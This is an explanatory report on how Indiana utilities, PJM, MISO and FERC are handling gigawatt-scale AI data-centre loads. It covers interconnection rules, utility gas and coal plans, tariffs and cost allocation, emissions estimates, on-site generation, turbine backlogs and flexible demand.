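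In November 2025, PJM's independent market monitor filed a complaint with FERC, arguing that PJM should hold large loads in a queue until there was enough generation and transmission to serve them. This stricter rule would protect other customers better than curtailment, but it would also delay a campus that takes two years to build until power plants that take nearly five were ready. FERC denied the complaint.

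FERC also rejected most of PJM's own plan on 9 October 2026, including proposals to curtail large loads that lacked matching new generation. These proposals appear to have been PJM's way of carrying out the January decision. FERC said the plan intruded on the states' authority and might discriminate between customers (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). States regulate sales to retail customers, including data centres that buy from a local utility. The decision leaves curtailment largely to the states (SEJ, 2026, *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers*). For a campus served by Indiana Michigan Power, the terms would then depend mainly on the utility's contract and the IURC.

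FERC allows interruptible connections in some cases. In December 2025 it ordered PJM to offer several kinds of service to data centres that share a site with a power plant. Foley's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM* describes one that gives the customer interruptible power until the utility completes the upgrades needed for full service. Another reserves a fixed amount of grid power, and PJM has to plan capacity only for that amount. For example, a 1 GW campus that gets 700 MW from its own plant could reserve 300 MW, but it would pay a penalty if the plant broke down and it drew more.

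Connecting early also uses up some of the spare capacity that keeps the grid reliable outside the peak. Utilities shut down plants and lines for maintenance in spring and autumn, when demand used to be low. Christopher Pilong of PJM told FERC in October 2026 that constant data-centre demand was like "a rising sea level" (PJM Inside Lines, *PJM, FERC Focus on Large Load Challenges at Tech Conference*, 2026). During unusually hot weather on 12–14 October, PJM had to use emergency procedures that Pilong said would not have been needed two or three years earlier. An agreement that allows cuts only on the hottest summer afternoons would not have helped that week.

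### MISO's fast track

Most of Indiana's large utilities belong to MISO, which has tried to speed up reviews without changing the kind of service customers receive. By July 2026 it had approved about two-thirds of the new large load that utilities had submitted for quick review that year. After approval, the utility still has to obtain the equipment and build the project.

MISO, PJM and the neighbouring Southwest Power Pool (SPP) have also proposed fast tracks for the power plants that are most ready or most needed. FERC approved PJM's in June 2026. It will take up to ten requests a year for two years (Howland, 2026, *FERC approves PJM fast-track review for ‘shovel-ready’ power projects*). Each plant must have at least 250 MW of capacity and be able to open within three years. If all 20 places went to plants of the minimum size, they would add 5 GW, about enough for two campuses the size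 of the completed New Carlisle. SPP's fast track had 36 active requests totalling 13.3 GW in the summer of 2026 (Climate Solutions Law, 2026).

Officials decide which projects enter these fast tracks by scoring each one. Works in Progress proposes auctioning the places instead, because developers know more than officials about their own chances of getting permits and finishing on time. Having to pay for a place would discourage speculative requests, but an auction would also favour power plants backed by AI companies, which can outbid most other customers. A fast track also doesn't shorten the wait for a transformer.

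### Federal orders to the grid operators

The federal government began pressing for faster connections in October 2025, when Energy Secretary Chris Wright directed FERC to start writing rules for large loads. The proposal drew more than 3,500 pages of public comments, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Orders Regional Grid Operators to Justify or Reform Tariff Provisions* (2026). On 18 June 2026 FERC responded by separately ordering six grid operators, including PJM and MISO, to defend their existing rules or propose better ones. *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (Sorg and Paullin, 2026) reports that the orders stopped short of what the Trump administration wanted.

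FERC proposed to define a large load as a commercial or industrial customer at a single site with a peak demand of at least 50 MW and a connection at 69 kV or more. Orrick's *FERC Show Cause Orders Signal Broad Reform to Large Load Interconnection Policies* (2026) explains that the definition leaves out data centres that share a site with a power plant. FERC asked grid operators for clearer application and study procedures, more openness about transmission costs, and new services for customers that can reduce their demand. In its order to PJM, it also raised the lack of ride-through requirements and limits on how fast demand may change.

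In its order to MISO, FERC likewise found that existing rules appear unreasonable because they do not adequately address large loads, according to Sharma Frank. Both of Indiana's grid operators may therefore have to change their rules while the state's largest campuses are under construction. FERC commissioner David LaCerte said the agency would dictate solutions if the operators failed to act (Howland 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision*).

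The operators originally had until 17 August to respond, but they could ask FERC for a pause of up to 90 days, according to the law firm Baker Botts. Patel (2026) reported on 19 November, in *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration*, that five of them had submitted reforms. PJM's filing included the one-year joint review. Others focused on flexible demand, rules for customers that bring their own capacity, and cost disclosure.

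Consumer advocates from five states in PJM's region object that FERC's order to PJM does not settle how to divide the cost of network upgrades (Howland, 2026, *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*). A faster process could make this problem worse, because utilities might commit to more upgrades before they know which campuses will open. FERC gives interested parties 30 days to reply to the operators' filings, so it is unlikely to decide on PJM's proposal before mid-December 2026. Until it does, a developer applying for 1 GW in northern Indiana has to choose a site without knowing which study process will apply.

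## How Indiana's utilities plan to supply the power, and who pays

A campus needs both a grid connection and a utility with enough power plants to supply it. Indiana's utilities mostly plan to burn more gas and to keep coal plants open longer, and they say the technology companies will cover the cost. Bills at Indiana Michigan Power support that claim so far, but customers have not started paying for most of the new plants.

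| Utility | Large customers | Planned supply | How they pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indiana Michigan Power | Amazon, Google, Microsoft | About 5,300 MW of gas by 2030 | Large-load tariff |
| NIPSCO | Amazon | About 2,600 MW of new gas plants, plus coal power | Special contract |
| AES Indiana | Google | One hybrid project and two battery projects | Special contract |
| Duke Energy Indiana | None signed | 1,476 MW of gas at Cayuga; coal kept longer | Not yet settled |

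### Indiana Michigan Power

Demand on Indiana Michigan Power's system could nearly double by 2030, according to *State Regulators Approve Indiana Michigan Power Plan to Meet Surging Demand* (Burke, 2026). The utility's main protection for its other customers is a large-load tariff, a set of contract terms for very large users that the IURC approved in February 2025. The utility negotiated the tariff with Amazon, Microsoft, Google, an industry association, Citizens Action Coalition and the Office of Utility Consumer Counselor (OUCC), the state agency that represents customers (Indiana Michigan Power, 2025).

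The tariff covers new loads of at least 70 MW at one site or 150 MW across several. Contracts run for at least 12 years after a ramp-up period of up to five years. Each month the customer pays for at least 80% of its contracted capacity, so a company that contracts for 1,000 MW and uses 500 MW pays for 800 MW. A customer needs the IURC's approval to cut its contracted capacity by more than 20% (Sailo, 2025, *IURC approves American Electric's I&M for large load tariff settlement*). Indianapolis Business Journal's *Indiana ratepayer advocates hail 'landmark' settlement with data centers, utility company* reported that ratepayer advocates celebrated the settlement.

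They were less happy with the utility's plan for new power plants. A 2025 state law, House Enrolled Act 1007, created a fast track for utilities whose demand is growing quickly. The IURC has 90 days to rule on a utility's general plan, which takes effect automatically if the IURC misses the deadline. The utility then submits each power plant separately, and the IURC has 120 days to decide on it. The Indiana General Assembly's *HEA 1007* (2025) includes planning, construction and operation in the costs of these plants.

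Indiana Michigan Power filed its plan in September 2025. The Indiana Utility Regulatory Commission's *Order of the Commission* (2026) describes objections from almost every side. The Indiana Office of Utility Consumer Counselor (OUCC) said the plan had too little detail on costs to show that rates would be reasonable. A group of cities, including Fort Wayne, wanted the utility to keep the costs of serving large customers separate, and to cover any unpaid costs itself if a data centre left. Google and an industrial group that included General Motors also said the plan did too little to protect customers.

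The utility settled with the OUCC, the industrial group and Amazon in December. Citizens Action Coalition and the cities did not oppose the settlement, and the IURC approved the modified plan on 28 January 2026.

The utility's forecast includes 5,290 MW of gas capacity by 2030. Of this, 3,600 MW would be combined-cycle plants, which use the exhaust heat of a gas turbine to generate more electricity. The other 1,690 MW would be simpler combustion turbines, which cost more to run and mainly operate when demand is high.

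Indiana Michigan Power has so far bought existing plants. In November 2025 the Indiana Utility Regulatory Commission (IURC) approved its purchase of an 870 MW gas plant in Oregon, Ohio (Indiana Michigan Power, 2025). The first plant under the fast track was Big Sandy, a 318 MW set of combustion turbines in West Virginia that opened in 2001. The IURC's *Order of the Commission* (2026) on Big Sandy, issued in September, puts the purchase price at about $300 million. The industrial group questioned whether the utility needed the plant, but the IURC found that the forecast growth in demand was happening and that the utility was short of capacity.

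Buying a working plant avoids the long wait to build and connect a new one, but it adds nothing to PJM's total supply because both plants already served that grid. Indiana Michigan Power gets a more secure supply, and other buyers in the region have less power available to buy.

### NIPSCO and GenCo

NIPSCO has put its data-centre power plants into a separate company, NIPSCO Generation, or GenCo. The IURC approved GenCo's creation in September 2025. Amazon pays NIPSCO under a special contract, NIPSCO buys power from GenCo under a power purchase agreement, and GenCo builds the plants. According to Yussman, GenCo sells only to NIPSCO and does not recover its costs from retail customers through regulated rates.

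In June 2026 the Indiana Utility Regulatory Commission (IURC) approved the 2,400 MW Amazon contract and about 2,600 MW of gas-based supply, according to Citizens Action Coalition's *Citizen Power* (2026). The IURC's *Order of the Commission* (2026) on GenCo shows that the company had asked the regulator to decline its usual jurisdiction over new power plants.

The 2,600 MW may not be enough. SUFG, the state's forecasting group, puts Indiana's reserve requirement from 2028 at 11.8% in summer and 36.1% in winter. As a rough guide, that means a constant load of 2,400 MW needs about 2,700 MW of capacity in summer and 3,300 MW in winter. NIPSCO also has a contract for coal power from Merom, a plant in south-western Indiana that its previous owner, Hoosier Energy, had planned to close in 2023.

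GenCo's structure protects households as long as Amazon pays for the plants over their whole lives. Inskeep told WFYI (2025) that customers could still face "some sort of residual risk". Amazon has until March 2029 to halve its planned load, and by then GenCo could have spent heavily on plants for the full amount. NIPSCO might find another data centre to use the spare capacity, but if it doesn't, the contract determines who bears the loss. Inskeep also objected that NIPSCO negotiates these contracts privately, so the public cannot judge whether the price is fair.

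### AES Indiana and Google

AES Indiana's plan for Google's Monrovia campus relies much less on new gas. New Project Media's *Indiana regulator clears AES Indiana's project to serve Google data center* lists one hybrid project and two battery projects, of 200 MW and 130 MW. Batteries help meet peak demand but do not generate electricity, so other plants will have to supply much of the campus's energy. The utility has also proposed a $4.4 billion gas expansion to serve data centres, according to Indiana Policy Review's *White Paper* (2025).

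The IURC approved the Google deal on 7 October 2026 and expects Google to pay at least 100% of the added cost of serving the campus. AES Indiana says Google will also contribute to the system's existing fixed costs, which would save other customers about $770 million over a contract of at least 15 years if Google uses as much power as forecast. At the contract's minimum demand, the contribution would be about $300 million.

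Spread over 15 years, $770 million is $51 million a year. AES Indiana has about half a million customers, so an equal share would be roughly $100 a year, or $8.50 a month. The minimum contribution would be worth about $3.30 a month per customer.

Citizens Action Coalition wanted Google's rates changed so that the company would pay its full share. In *IURC Must Prioritize Public Interest in AES Indiana Data Center Proposal*, the group also asked the IURC to publish the rates, the length of the contract and the name of the Google affiliate that signed it.

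The deal has also reopened an earlier rate decision. In June the IURC approved a $71 million rate increase for AES Indiana, based on evidence gathered before the Google project was public. Indiana Public Media's *IURC agrees to reconsider AES Indiana rate case following Google, BlackRock developments* (2026) reports that the regulator agreed in September to take more evidence, which Inskeep called "very unusual". Citizens Action Coalition says the utility had played down the chance of a large data centre coming to its territory. Google will bring in a lot of revenue but also add costs, so a new calculation could support rates higher or lower than those approved in June.

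### Duke Energy Indiana

Duke is building for growth without a signed contract from any large data centre. It asked to replace the two coal units at its Cayuga power station with two gas units, for $3.3 billion including transmission upgrades. Giant FM's *OUCC recommends denial of new Duke natural gas fired power plant* gives the gas units' capacity as 1,476 MW. That is 470 MW more than the coal units, according to Indianapolis Business Journal's *Duke Energy Indiana seeks OK for natural-gas units at Cayuga*, so about two-thirds of the new capacity would replace coal.

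The OUCC recommended that the IURC reject the project as proposed, but the IURC seems to have approved it. Phillips and colleagues noted in December 2025 that the IURC had recently approved another 2,346 MW of gas, which is exactly the combined capacity of Cayuga and the plant in Oregon, Ohio.

Duke wanted customers to start paying for the plant during construction, which it said would save $812 million in financing costs over the plant's life. It estimated a rate increase of about 5.4% between 2026 and 2031. Citizens Action Coalition's *Duke wants another $3.3 billion after getting $244 million rate hike* put the increase at $29 a month by 2031. That is far more than Duke's estimate, which would add about $8 to a $150 monthly bill.

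In December 2026 DiGangi reported that Duke wanted another $431 million for its coal plants and grid. Any future data centre would help pay these costs, but existing customers will cover them until one arrives.

### The cheapest supply in SUFG's model

SUFG also used an optimisation program to find which new plants would meet demand in its base and data-centre scenarios at the lowest total cost while keeping the required reserves.

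| New capacity selected | Base scenario | With data centres |
|---|---|---|
| Combined-cycle gas, 2030 | 1,093 MW | 8,867 MW |
| Combined-cycle gas, 2035 | 4,209 MW | 17,999 MW |
| Wind, 2035 | 7,603 MW | 12,000 MW |
| Solar, 2035 | 780 MW | 0 MW |

With data centres, the program selects more than four times as much combined-cycle gas by 2035 as it does without them. It would probably select somewhat less gas if SUFG had not capped new wind at 12,000 MW, a limit the data-centre scenario reaches in 2029. It selects no small nuclear reactors in either scenario.

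Indiana Michigan Power's gas forecast, GenCo and Cayuga total about 9,400 MW, compared with 15,000 MW in the SUFG scenario for 2032. The utilities may need less new gas than SUFG's program selected because they are keeping some coal plants that SUFG expected to close. The program also adds 1,860 MW of combined-cycle gas by 2026, although SUFG published the results in December 2025. The results therefore show which plants would be cheapest but give little indication of how fast utilities could get turbines and build the plants.

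So much gas generation would make costs sensitive to the price of fuel. SUFG assumes that the price of gas will rise from just over $2 per million British thermal units (BTU) in 2024 to about $4 in 2035, after inflation. A modern combined-cycle plant burns around 6.5 million BTU of gas to produce a megawatt-hour. If 18,000 MW of these plants averaged 70% of capacity, each $1 increase in the price per million BTU would add about $700 million a year to fuel costs.

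The data centres raise the total system cost over 20 years by 57% in present-value terms, meaning that SUFG discounts later costs to make them comparable with costs today. This figure covers building new plants and running both old and new ones, minus income such as market sales and tax credits. It leaves out three large items:

- the utilities' remaining investment in existing power plants, and the return they earn on it
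- the existing wires and debt
- new transmission and distribution equipment for the data centres

Bills could therefore rise by much less than 57%, or even fall. Suppose Indiana's electricity costs $100 in total, of which SUFG's figure covers $60. A 57% increase in that part adds $34, for a total of $134. If electricity sales rise by 60%, the average cost per unit falls by 16%. The cost of new transmission lines would offset some of that fall. The average also doesn't show how regulators divide the cost between data centres and households.

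SUFG's rate model could not settle that question, because it spreads the cost of new plants over all customers, but the tariff and GenCo are supposed to charge most of that cost to the data centres.

### Coal plants and emissions

In its base forecast, SUFG expects the capacity of Indiana's existing and approved resources to fall from 22,700 MW in 2025 to 16,800 MW in 2035, mostly because old plants close. Postponing some of those closures is the quickest way to serve new demand, since the plants already have grid connections.

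Duke's 3,132 MW Gibson station is the largest example and the second-largest coal plant in the country. Duke had planned to convert two of the plant's five units by 2030 to burn gas as well as coal, replace two others with gas units and close the fifth, according to Inside Climate News' *The Country's Second-Largest Coal Plant May Get a Three-Year Reprieve From Retirement*. Indiana Public Media (2026) reports that Duke later cited data centres as one reason for keeping Gibson's coal units open longer.

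In December 2025, the federal Department of Energy also used emergency powers under the Federal Power Act to order NIPSCO and CenterPoint to keep three coal units available shortly before they were due to close. Two are NIPSCO units at Wheatfield, and the third is at CenterPoint's Culley plant. Each order lasts up to 90 days, and the department can renew it. The department cited the risk of shortages across MISO, so Indiana's data centres are at most part of the reason.

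Citizens Action Coalition estimates that supplying the contracted data centres could raise carbon emissions from Indiana's power sector by 11% to 116% by 2032, depending only on which of five mixes of power plants is used. All five estimates assume that the full contracted load appears.

Coal plants typically emit about one tonne of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, and new combined-cycle gas plants about 0.4 tonnes. At these rates, emissions would reach the high end of the range only if almost all of the data centres' 81.3 TWh came from coal. Supplying all of it from new gas plants would raise emissions by about 46%. The low end would require roughly three-quarters of the electricity to come from sources with no emissions.

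The utilities plan to use mostly gas with some coal, which suggests an increase of around 50% or more if all the demand appears. If the data centres run at 70% of capacity instead of 90%, the group's range shrinks to about 9–90%.

### How a large customer changes other people's bills

A new customer lowers other people's bills if it pays more than it costs to serve, and raises them if it pays less. A utility has fixed costs, such as plants and wires, and variable costs, mainly fuel. Whatever a data centre pays above its variable costs goes towards the fixed costs, including those of the new plants it needs:

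change in others' bills = new fixed costs − (data centre's payments − its variable costs)

Suppose a utility's existing customers use 20 TWh a year. A new 1 GW data centre uses another 8 TWh and pays $60 per megawatt-hour, or $480 million. This is close to the $493 million that Citizens Action Coalition calculated for a customer of that size at Indiana Michigan Power. If fuel and other variable costs are $30 per megawatt-hour, the utility has $240 million left for fixed costs.

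The utility needs 1,150 MW of capacity, including a reserve. It might buy old plants for about $1,000 per kilowatt, close to Big Sandy's price, or build new ones for $2,240 per kilowatt, the cost of Cayuga. If owning a plant costs 10% of its price each year and new wires add $25 million a year, the fixed costs come to about $140 million a year with old plants and $280 million with new ones.

| Case | New fixed costs | Data centre pays towards them | Yearly bill of a home using 10 MWh |
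|---|---|---|---|
| Old plants, full demand | $140m | $240m | falls by $50 |
| New plants, full demand | $280m | $240m | rises by $20 |
| New plants, half the demand, no minimum payment | $280m | $120m | rises by $80 |
| New plants, half the demand, 80% minimum | $280m | $192m | rises by $44 |

The minimum payment nearly halves the damage when a data centre uses less power than it promised, but it can't make up for a rate that was set too low. The same data centre can lower bills at first and raise them later, once the utility has no cheap old plants left to buy.

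### The evidence from Indiana's bills

Indiana Michigan Power offers the best evidence that data centres can lower bills. It cut its rates twice in the first half of 2026, and in August it proposed a further $59 million reduction for residential customers. *Indiana power provider proposes $59 million rate cut for state* (Tom's Hardware) puts the saving at about $100 a year for a home that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month. The utility attributes the saving to increased revenue from data centres and other large customers. It also wants to freeze rates for three years. The IURC should decide by June 2027.

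In its September order, the regulator likewise expected revenue from new demand to exceed Big Sandy's cost in 2027, which would lower bills if nothing else changed.

Both findings come from early in the build-out. New Carlisle already pays for more than a gigawatt, but Big Sandy and the Ohio plant together provide less than a quarter of the gas capacity that Indiana Michigan Power expects to need by 2030. The fast-track plan also recovers costs through a separate charge, which a freeze on base rates would not necessarily limit. A better test will come around 2030, when customers start paying for the larger plants.

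Citizens Action Coalition mainly objects to the share of those costs that data centres must pay. According to Indiana Policy Review, the 2025 law requires large users to cover 80%. (This is separate from the tariff's 80% minimum payment, which depends on a customer's contracted capacity.) In Earthjustice's *Indiana Utility I&M Proposes More Than $7 Billion Generation Plan*, the coalition complained in November 2025 that Indiana Michigan Power's plan did not assign that 80% to the data centres. The utility argued that its tariff already protected other customers.

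Even if the data centres paid 80% of a $7 billion plan, $1.4 billion would remain. Divided equally among the utility's 484,000 Indiana customers, that is about $2,900 each, spread over the lives of the plants. Data centres might also pay some of this through their ordinary rates.

Other Indiana customers have seen large increases, but data centres cannot have caused most of them. The state's average household price rose by 11.5% in the year to May 2025, compared with 6.5% nationally, according to Axios' *Indiana electricity costs rise amid data center boom* (2025). New Carlisle's first buildings were only running by that June. AES Indiana's monthly bill for 1,000 kilowatt-hours rose from $135 in July 2023 to $178 in July 2026, according to the August issue of Citizens Action Coalition's *Citizen Power* (2026), while Google's Monrovia campus was still under construction. SUFG expects prices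 to rise 52% by 2034 even without the new campuses, mainly because of investment in wires and power plants.

National studies disagree less than their titles suggest about whether other customers subsidise data centres. *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), a review by the consultancy E3, finds no evidence of such subsidies in the past, and some of the analyses it covers find that data centres pay more than it costs to serve them. But E3 warns that regulators will have to keep updating how they divide costs to prevent subsidies as demand grows. *Extracting Profits from the Public* (Martin and Peskoe, 2025) explains how utilities can offer technology companies discounts and recover the money from other customers.

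### Transmission costs and PJM's wholesale prices

A utility can easily charge a data centre for the substation on its site. Upgrades to the regional grid are harder to assign because they serve many customers in several states. *Are data centers really paying their share?* (Paullin, 2026) uses AES Indiana's Google deal as an example. The companies and regulators say that Google will pay for the whole $737 million project. Citizens Action Coalition is concerned that other customers could have to pay for $74 million of transmission upgrades, according to *Indiana approves AES plan to power Google data center in Monrovia* (Cassel, 2026).

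The sums are larger in PJM, where the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, found that about $4 billion in data-centre connection costs had gone onto customers' bills. Data Center Frontier's *Study Finds $4B in Data Center Grid Costs Shifted to Consumers* (2025) explains that PJM blends equipment built for one customer into its regional transmission plans, which makes the cost hard to trace.

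An opinion piece in Utility Dive criticises a 1994 federal policy under which a transmission customer pays either a share of the whole network's cost or the cost of its own upgrades, but not both. If a data centre's share of the network is $50 million a year and its upgrades cost $30 million, it pays $50 million. The piece argues that the data centre should pay $80 million. This would protect other customers, but it could overcharge the data centre for lines that other customers also use.

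Data centres can also raise bills through wholesale prices, even for customers of utilities that serve no data centres. PJM holds auctions in which power plant owners offer to have their plants available at the peak, and every buyer pays the price of the most expensive plant PJM needs. A small shortage can therefore raise the price of all the capacity in the auction. PJM's independent market monitor recalculated the results of the auction that raised capacity costs from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion, leaving out existing and expected data-centre load. It attributed about $9.3 billion of the total to data centres.

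Tom's Hardware reports price increases of up to 76% on PJM's grid. Indiana Michigan Power's customers have avoided much of this, partly because the utility meets its PJM capacity obligation with its own plants and contracts instead of relying on the auction. Other buyers in PJM can lose supply as a result. Big Sandy's previous owner, for example, had sold the plant's capacity in PJM's auctions through mid-2028. After that, Indiana Michigan Power plans to use the capacity for its own customers, and the other buyers will have to replace it.

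## On-site generation, flexible demand and training across several sites

A technology company that does not want to wait for its utility to power a large cluster can build its own power plant, accept occasional power cuts in return for an earlier grid connection, or divide a training run among several smaller sites. These options cost extra, but waiting is expensive too. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) values an hour of computing on Nvidia's H100 chip at its market rental price of $2.40. A 1 GW campus could run about 760,000 of these chips, so a year's delay would cost roughly $16 billion in lost computing.

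### Power plants at the data centre

Most on-site plants burn natural gas. A gas turbine works like a jet engine that turns a generator. The largest turbines produce hundreds of megawatts each, while those adapted from aircraft engines produce tens. Piston engines are usually even smaller, so an operator can add capacity a few megawatts at a time. Fuel cells turn gas into electricity through a chemical reaction instead of burning it, so they emit much less air pollution. Solar panels need no fuel, but a site that relies on them needs batteries for nights and cloudy days.

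An "islanded" data centre, one with no grid connection, also needs extra turbines, batteries or diesel generators in case some of its equipment fails. On a large grid, many other power plants make up the difference when one fails.

A company can avoid some of this cost by using its own plant only until the grid connection is ready. Ghosh, Mohammed and Sadi (2026), in *A Phased Development Framework Enabling Islanded Operation of Sustainable AI Data Centers*, set out a schedule for doing so:

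| Months from start | What the site has |
|---|---|
| About 24 | Gas turbines or engines, with batteries; first buildings running |
| About 36 | Main transformer and high-voltage circuit breaker installed and tested |
| 48–60 | Grid connection; some generators stay as backup |

The 24 months depend on ordering equipment with short delivery times. For example, Ghosh and colleagues choose open-air circuit breakers because enclosed switchgear takes longer to arrive. In their simulations, gas generators and batteries together supplied the site reliably before the grid connection was ready.

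### Why faster power can be worth a higher price

Newkirk and colleagues, who work at Carnegie Mellon University and the University of California, Berkeley, compared on-site supply with a grid connection across the continental United States. Their method had four steps:

1. They modelled the hourly demand of a data centre with 100,000 H100s, using measurements of real training and the local weather, which determines how much cooling the site needs. The power supply had to handle a peak of about 131 MW.
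2. At each of 4,317 locations, they searched for the cheapest solar or gas plant that could run the whole site in at least 99% of hours.
3. They divided each plant's lifetime cost by the electricity it would deliver, and compared the result with local grid prices.
4. They added the value of the computing lost during construction or while waiting for the grid, at $2.40 per chip-hour.

The solar designs came in two versions. The conventional one converts the panels' direct current (DC) into the alternating current (AC) that grids use, then back into DC for the chips. The other uses DC throughout, which lowers the average lifetime cost by 18%, or 9 cents per kilowatt-hour. In West Texas, the DC version costs 27 cents per kilowatt-hour and the AC version costs 33 cents.

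| Supply | Time to first power | Example cost per kWh | Locations where it is cheapest, counting delay | Same, if gas takes only 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar and batteries (DC) | 24 months | 27 cents (West Texas) | 85% | 56% |
| On-site gas | about 48 months | 25–30 cents for a 10–20 MW plant, much less for a large one | almost none | 35% |
| Grid | 30–60 months | 5.5 cents (Houston) | 15% | 9% |

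The grid is nearly always the cheapest option if delay is ignored, but counting delay can change the answer, as the West Texas site shows. Its chips draw about 100 MW on average, or 0.88 TWh a year. If grid power cost 6 cents per kWh, solar at 27 cents would add about $184 million to the yearly bill. Over 25 years, that extra cost has a present value of about $2.1 billion at the 7% discount rate that Newkirk and colleagues use.

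The same 100,000 chips produce $2.1 billion of computing in a year, so starting one year earlier roughly pays for 25 years of expensive power. Where a grid connection takes five years, solar is a much better choice because it starts three years earlier. In Georgia and East Texas, a connection takes about three years and power costs less than 6 cents, so the grid is still the better choice.

This result depends heavily on the value of a chip-hour. Counting the full $2.40 makes sense if the company has already bought the chips and they are sitting idle. But a company that knows its power will be late can buy the chips later, and then it loses only the profit it would have made on them. At the median location, solar beats the grid only if a chip-hour is worth at least $1.61, so a company that would lose $1 per chip-hour of delay should choose the grid in most places. However, Newkirk and colleagues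 argue that computing for frontier models is probably worth more than its rental price, which would favour solar, the faster option.

The grid waiting times are also uncertain, because they come from the queue for new power plants rather than the queue for new customers. Amazon's first buildings at New Carlisle were running 16 months after land clearing began, eight months less than the study allows for solar. Amazon must have requested the connection before clearing the land, though, so the full wait was longer. The grid prices, however, may understate the cost of grid power, because they leave out any new lines and substations the data centre needs.

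Solar would be hard to use for a gigawatt campus in Indiana. Its cost depends less on annual sunshine than on the worst five cloudy days, because the batteries have to last through them. Solar costs 21 cents at a site in Colorado and 61 cents at one on the foggy northern California coast, although the two get almost the same annual sunlight.

Land is another problem. If panels average 20% of their rated output, which is optimistic for Indiana, a campus that draws 800 MW on average needs at least 4,000 MW of them, before any extra for cloudy weeks. At the study's 4.17 acres per megawatt, they would cover nearly 17,000 acres, more than eight times the size of the New Carlisle site. Newkirk and colleagues assume that developers can get the land without delay, but many Indiana counties already restrict the data centres themselves. The all-DC design is also unproven at this scale, and some of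 its safety equipment is not yet on the market.

Gas suits a campus of this size better than solar because its cost per kilowatt-hour falls steeply as plants get larger, while the cost of solar barely changes. In eastern Colorado, gas becomes cheaper than solar at about 30 MW, before counting delay. If companies could build gas plants in three years, gas would be the cheapest option in much of the Midwest even after counting delay. Whether they can depends mainly on how soon they can get turbines.

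### The wait for gas turbines

Martucci (2026), in *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*, reported in July that GE Vernova was taking reservations for turbines to be delivered in 2031. Siemens Energy had a backlog of nearly 70 GW in August and had booked 15 GW of orders in a single quarter. Its customers were waiting three years or more, according to Penrod (2026), in *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*. Newkirk and colleagues cite waits of four to seven years, depending on the turbine model.

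The three-year gas scenario is therefore out of reach for most companies that order a large turbine now. Even the main scenario assumes delivery in 36 months, the fastest time a manufacturer had reported, followed by another year of construction. A company with a 2031 delivery would have power in late 2031 at the earliest, and probably in 2032, which is no faster than a five-year wait for the grid. Companies that reserved turbines earlier are in a much better position.

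If GE Vernova delivers its 116 GW by the end of 2031, it will ship about 21 GW a year to all its customers worldwide. American AI data centres would need to add about 17 GW a year to grow from an estimated 15 GW at the start of 2026 to the 100 GW that Ostrovsky projects for 2030. AI companies would have to outbid most of GE Vernova's other customers to supply that growth from its turbines alone. Those customers include utilities, which need the same equipment to serve data centres through the grid, so an AI company that gets a turbine for its own site may delay a utility's plant.

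Manufacturers are responding to the shortage. GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Power are expanding production, and the Italian company Ansaldo Energia has returned to the American market, according to *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market* (Patel, 2026). Siemens Energy also plans to make 50% more transformers by 2030, which would help with grid connections too.

Orders have kept growing since the summer. Siemens Energy's total order book reached €164 billion at the end of its 2026 financial year. *Elevated demand for gas turbines could persist through 2035* (Penrod, 2026) reports that the company's executives do not expect the American midterm elections to slow data centres' turbine orders. GE Vernova's total order book grew by $20 billion in the third quarter, according to the German market report *GE Vernova* (2026). Turbine orders may be slowing, though, as the title of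 Industrial Info Resources' *GE Vernova Touts Strong, if Slower, Gas Turbine Orders* suggests.

### xAI's turbines in Memphis

The best-known example of fast on-site power is xAI's Colossus 1 in Memphis, Tennessee. Ostrovsky reports that the company brought 140 MW online in 122 days using hastily assembled gas turbines. EPRI estimates that the site had at least 100,000 H100s. At $2.40 per chip-hour, their use would be worth $5.8 million a day. Starting after 122 days instead of waiting two years for a solar project would be worth about $3.5 billion.

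The turbines reportedly lacked pollution controls. In 2025, researchers at the University of Tennessee analysed air quality for the magazine TIME and found that nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate respiratory diseases, had spiked in nearby neighbourhoods after the turbines arrived. Comparisons of cost per kilowatt-hour leave out this harm to neighbours, but it can cause a company to lose the local support it needs to build there again.

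Other companies can't count on repeating xAI's speed. Newkirk and colleagues note that data-centre owners can use rented turbines and spare power plants for now, but that a continuing build-out will use these up. A larger site also needs a large gas pipeline. In October 2025, Epoch AI reported in *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* that it knew of no planned AI data centre with more than 1 GW of off-grid generation.

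By then, Colossus also had a grid connection. It drew power from the grid outside peak hours and used its own generators at the peak. A company that has already paid for generators can reduce the strain on the grid this way without stopping any chips.

### Spare capacity outside the peak

Because utilities build for the peak, a new customer that cuts its demand in those few hours may not need any new power plants.

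At Duke University, Norris and colleagues estimated how much new load could fit in this way. They used hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 for 22 grid regions that account for 95% of national peak demand. For each region, they took the highest summer demand and the highest winter demand in those years as seasonal limits. They then added a constant new load to every hour and calculated how much of it the operator would have to cut:

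cut = existing demand + new load − seasonal limit (or zero, if this is negative)

For example, if the limit is 100 GW and the new load is 10 GW, an hour with 96 GW of existing demand requires a cut of 6 GW, while an hour with 85 GW requires none. Norris and colleagues raised the new load until the cuts averaged 0.25% of the electricity that load could use in a year, then repeated the calculation with higher percentages.

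| Average yearly cut | New load, United States | MISO | PJM | Hours with any cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 11.6 GW | 13.3 GW | 85 |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 14.8 GW | 17.8 GW | 177 |
| 1% | 126 GW | 18.5 GW | 23.6 GW | 366 |

Under the 0.25% limit, a data centre would have about 50 interruptions a year, lasting 1.7 hours on average. In nearly nine out of ten affected hours, it could keep at least half its power, so the 85 hours of cuts would take away only as much electricity as it would use in about 22 hours at full power.

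At that limit, Indiana's 10.3 GW of contracted data centres would take about 40% of the room in MISO and PJM combined. MISO expects 8 to 14 GW of new data centres in 2026 and 2027, which could fill all of its room. Flexible demand is therefore better suited to bringing campuses online early than to permanently replacing new power plants.

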